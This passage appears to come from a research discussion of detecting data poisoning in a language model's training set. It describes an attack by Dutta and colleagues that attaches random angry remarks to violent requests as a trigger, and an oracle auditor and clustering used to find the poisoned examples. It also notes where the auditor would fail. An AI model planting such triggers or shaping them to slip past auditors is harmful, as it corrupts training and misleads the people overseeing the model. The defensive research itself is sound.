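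The oracle auditor benefited from the way Dutta and colleagues built the attack. They attached angry remarks to violent requests at random, so a complaint about a cancelled plan could follow a question about poison. The auditor's instructions were to look for this mismatch and flag anger only if it seemed detached from the request. These instructions would work less well if the remark matched the request, as it might if the user were really angry. A fair test of false alarms would include many messages from angry users, because an auditor that flags all anger would remove legitimate data.

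Dutta and colleagues point out that writing the oracle's instructions takes substantial prior knowledge of the trigger. Clustering might supply some of that knowledge. An inspector who clustered the violent prompts and noticed angry endings in one group could describe them to the auditor and have it check the rest of the dataset. The clusters would not need to separate the poisoned examples cleanly, as long as one cluster contained enough of them for a person to see the pattern.
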